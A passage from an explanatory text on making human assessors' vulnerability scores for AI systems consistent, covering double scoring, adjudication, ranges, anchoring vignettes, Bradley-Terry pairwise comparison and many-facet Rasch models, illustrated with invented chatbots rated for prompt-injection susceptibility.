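"Accuracy" in these studies usually means closeness to experts' reference scores. If a trainer used OWASP's example of shattered gradients, assessors would learn to give a broken defence 0.2, and the training would count as a success. The reference scores therefore need at least as much care as the training session. Preparing good cases also takes the most effort, because the trainer has to replace them as attacks and defences change.

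### Double scoring, adjudication and ranges

Double scoring reveals disagreements that training did not prevent. Two assessors score each system without seeing each other's scores. If the scores differ by more than a preset limit, a third person, the adjudicator, reads both assessors' reasons and decides.

The limit determines how many assessments are needed. Ana and Ben chose different bands for three of the ten chatbots in the earlier table. Sending only those three to an adjudicator would bring the total to 23 assessments, compared with 10 for a single assessor. If differences of 0.2 within a band also counted, the adjudicator would assess five chatbots.

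An adjudicator should find out why two assessors disagree instead of just averaging their scores. Averaging Ana's 0.3 and Ben's 0.5 gives 0.4, a medium score that neither of them gave, and leaves the rule about missing controls unsettled. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the filter checks attachments, someone can look it up or test it. If they disagree about how to read the rubric, the adjudicator can choose an interpretation and record it for future cases. Over time, these decisions would supply the boundary examples that early AIVSS lacks.

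The organisation should keep the original scores, because a file of only the final decisions makes the assessors look unanimous. Double scoring does not reveal errors that both assessors make, such as the score of 0.2 for the bank's chatbot.

When assessors can't settle a disagreement, a range is more accurate than a single score. The owner learns more from "0.3 to 0.5, depending on whether two of the three controls are enough" than from 0.4, and can also see whether the disagreement matters. A company that repairs everything in the medium band or above needs to resolve a range of 0.3 to 0.5, because the decision to repair depends on it. It can ignore a range of 0.5 to 0.6, since it would make the repair at either score.

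The range should also be carried through the formula, so that the final score is a range too. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben disagreed about the multiplier for defences in AIVSS 0.8, so the final result would be "7.5 to 9.0, high or critical". The main practical objection is that dashboards and contracts often have room for only one number. A range also covers only the disagreements that somebody noticed, so it will be narrow and wrong if every assessor has overlooked the same weakness.

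### Anchoring vignettes

Some disagreements reflect how strict assessors are in general much more than the system being scored. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues developed a method for a similar problem in surveys, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2004. Asked how much say they had in government, respondents in China reported more than respondents in Mexico, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less political influence. Comparing each person's answer with their own ratings of the descriptions reversed the order of the two countries.

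Anchoring vignettes are descriptions that each assessor scores, unlike worked examples, which come with scores already assigned. An assessor's other scores are then interpreted only by their position relative to the scores that assessor gave the vignettes.

Suppose Ana, a lenient assessor, and Ben, a strict one, score three invented chatbots for vulnerability to prompt injection. They also score the furniture shop's agent and a travel agency's agent.

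| Case | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette 1: layered defences, 1 of 100 attacks succeeds | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vignette 2: basic filter, 15 of 100 succeed | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Vignette 3: no defences, 70 of 100 succeed | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Furniture shop's agent | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Travel agency's agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score can fall in one of seven positions relative to three vignettes: below all three, level with one of them, between two neighbours, or above all three. If the positions are numbered from the bottom, both assessors place the furniture shop's agent in position 3, between vignettes 1 and 2. Their scores differ by 0.2 only because Ben scores everything higher.

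Ana and Ben gave the travel agency's agent the same score, but Ana puts it above vignette 2, in position 5, while Ben puts it below, in position 3. An ordinary check would have counted their scores as perfect agreement.

The method depends on two assumptions. One is response consistency, meaning that an assessor uses the scale the same way for vignettes and real systems. It fails if Ana is strict with the imaginary chatbots in the vignettes but generous to an agent her own team built. Her agent's score would then be too low relative to the vignettes, and the corrected score would look objective while still containing her bias. A company can reduce this risk by having people score only other teams' systems.

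The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that all assessors understand each vignette as describing the same level of vulnerability. It fails if "basic filter" makes Ana think of a list of banned words and Ben of a trained detection model. It also fails if one assessor judges how often attacks succeed and another judges how much damage they do. If vignette 2 were an email assistant and vignette 3 a recipe chatbot, the assessor judging damage might score the email assistant higher, although attacks on it succeed less often. A reversed order like this at least reveals the problem. If an assessor gives two vignettes the same score, some systems will also have a range of possible positions instead of one.

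Three vignettes for each of the 39 items in early AIVSS would add 117 scores per assessor, so a company would probably write them only for the items that assessors disagree on most.

### Pairwise comparison

Assessors can also avoid the scale by making pairwise comparisons, in which they choose the more vulnerable of two systems. A strict assessor and a lenient one can make the same choice, and neither sees a printed number that could anchor their judgment.

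Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for turning such choices into a scale in 1952. Each system *i* has a positive strength *s*, which here stands for how vulnerable the assessors judge it to be:

P(assessor chooses *i* over *j*) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose 20 assessors compare three agents.

| Comparison | Choices |
|---|---|
| Furniture shop's agent more vulnerable than a museum's | 15 of 20 |
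| Travel agency's agent more vulnerable than the furniture shop's | 15 of 20 |
| Travel agency's agent more vulnerable than the museum's | 18 of 20 |

Strengths of 1 for the museum, 3 for the furniture shop and 9 for the travel agency fit these results exactly. The model predicts 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, for each of the first two comparisons and 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, for the last. Real data rarely fit exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that fit best.

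On a logarithmic scale, the two steps between neighbouring agents are equal, because each corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. This gives the distances a meaning that early AIVSS scores lack. However, the distances describe the assessors' choices, so equal steps do not imply equal differences in attack success rates, which might be 1%, 2% and 60% for the three agents. If all 20 assessors had chosen the travel agency's agent both times, its strength in the model would not have been finite.

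The comparisons also cannot show which band an agent belongs in. Strengths of 10, 30 and 90 predict the same choices as 1, 3 and 9, so the three agents could all be well defended or all be dangerous. To place the bands, assessors also have to compare the agents with reference cases whose bands are already known. Suppose the reference case at the boundary between low and medium gets a strength of 2, and the one at the boundary between medium and critical/high gets 6. The museum's agent is then low, the furniture shop's medium and the travel agency's critical/high. If the reference cases had strengths of 10 and 30 instead, all three agents would be low.

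The number of possible pairs grows from 45 for 10 systems to 1,225 for 50. Assessors can skip many of them as long as the remaining comparisons connect all the systems. CVSS's maintainers compared 66 combinations of answers this way, without comparing all 2,145 possible pairs.

Assessors still need a carefully worded question. They could take "Which system is more vulnerable?" to be about ease of attack or damage, so "Which would an attacker trick into breaking its rules more often in 100 attempts?" is better. If assessors choose A over B, B over C and C over A much more often than chance would explain, they are probably judging more than one quality, and a single scale will not describe their choices well.

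### Estimating strictness from ordinary scores

An organisation that already has many scores may be able to estimate strictness without vignettes or comparisons. A many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s from the work of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, treats each score as the joint result of the system, the item and the assessor. For band *k* and the band just below it:

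ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = vulnerability + strictness − item threshold − band threshold

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the assessor chooses the higher band over the lower one. The thresholds allow for items and bands in which high scores are rare. Suppose Ana is equally likely to put a borderline agent in the low or medium band. If Ben's strictness is 0.8 higher, his odds of choosing medium are e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as high, so he will pick medium 69% of the time when choosing between those two bands. The model can estimate this difference in strictness from all their scores and remove it.

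Assessors have to score some of the same systems, or be linked through a chain of colleagues with overlapping systems. If Ana scores only banks' agents and Ben scores only startups' agents, the model cannot separate Ben's strictness from weaker security at startups. The AIVSS trial on payment threats had a suitable overlap because all participants scored five threats in common.

The model's basic form also assumes that each assessor's strictness stays constant. If Ben is strict about missing controls but relaxed about missing logs, a single correction will make some of his scores worse. The model also cannot remove ordinary inconsistency, like that in the nine-month CVSS study. A small company with two assessors and a dozen agents would have too little data for the model and would do better to have the assessors discuss their differences.

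### When every assessor is wrong

The example of thermometer encoding shows which methods can catch an error that all assessors share. Suppose a company's image classifier relies on this defence, and everyone there believes it works, but nobody has tested it.

| Method | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | The question about exploitation can expose it, because researchers published a successful attack in 2018 |
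| Consequence categories | It does not affect the consequence, but can still affect a judgement about ease of attack |
| Frame-of-reference training | Assessors learn it if the reference score is wrong, and unlearn it if the score comes from a proper test |
| Double scoring | Both assessors give 0.2, so nobody calls the adjudicator |
| Reporting a range | The range is narrow, perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 |
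| Anchoring vignettes | Everyone places the classifier too low relative to the vignettes |
| Pairwise comparison | Assessors choose an undefended classifier as more vulnerable |
| Many-facet Rasch model | The assessors appear equally strict, so the model has nothing to correct |

Double scoring, ranges and Rasch models use only the assessors' own beliefs, so by themselves they can improve agreement but cannot show that a score is right. Vignettes and pairwise comparisons have the same limit unless someone has tested the cases. Decision trees and consequence categories do somewhat better because assessors can check the answers to some of their questions outside the rubric. But a correct answer about published attacks does not show that the resulting action is the best one.

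A company can check whether assessors' scores are correct, as well as whether they agree, by using cases with measured attack success rates in its training, vignettes and comparisons. It could attack five of its systems under the same conditions and ask assessors who have not seen the results to rank the systems by vulnerability. Assessors who ranked a model with only thermometer encoding as safer than one with only adversarial training, for example, would be demonstrably wrong, even if they agreed closely. The company would have to repeat the attacks periodically as attackers' methods improve.
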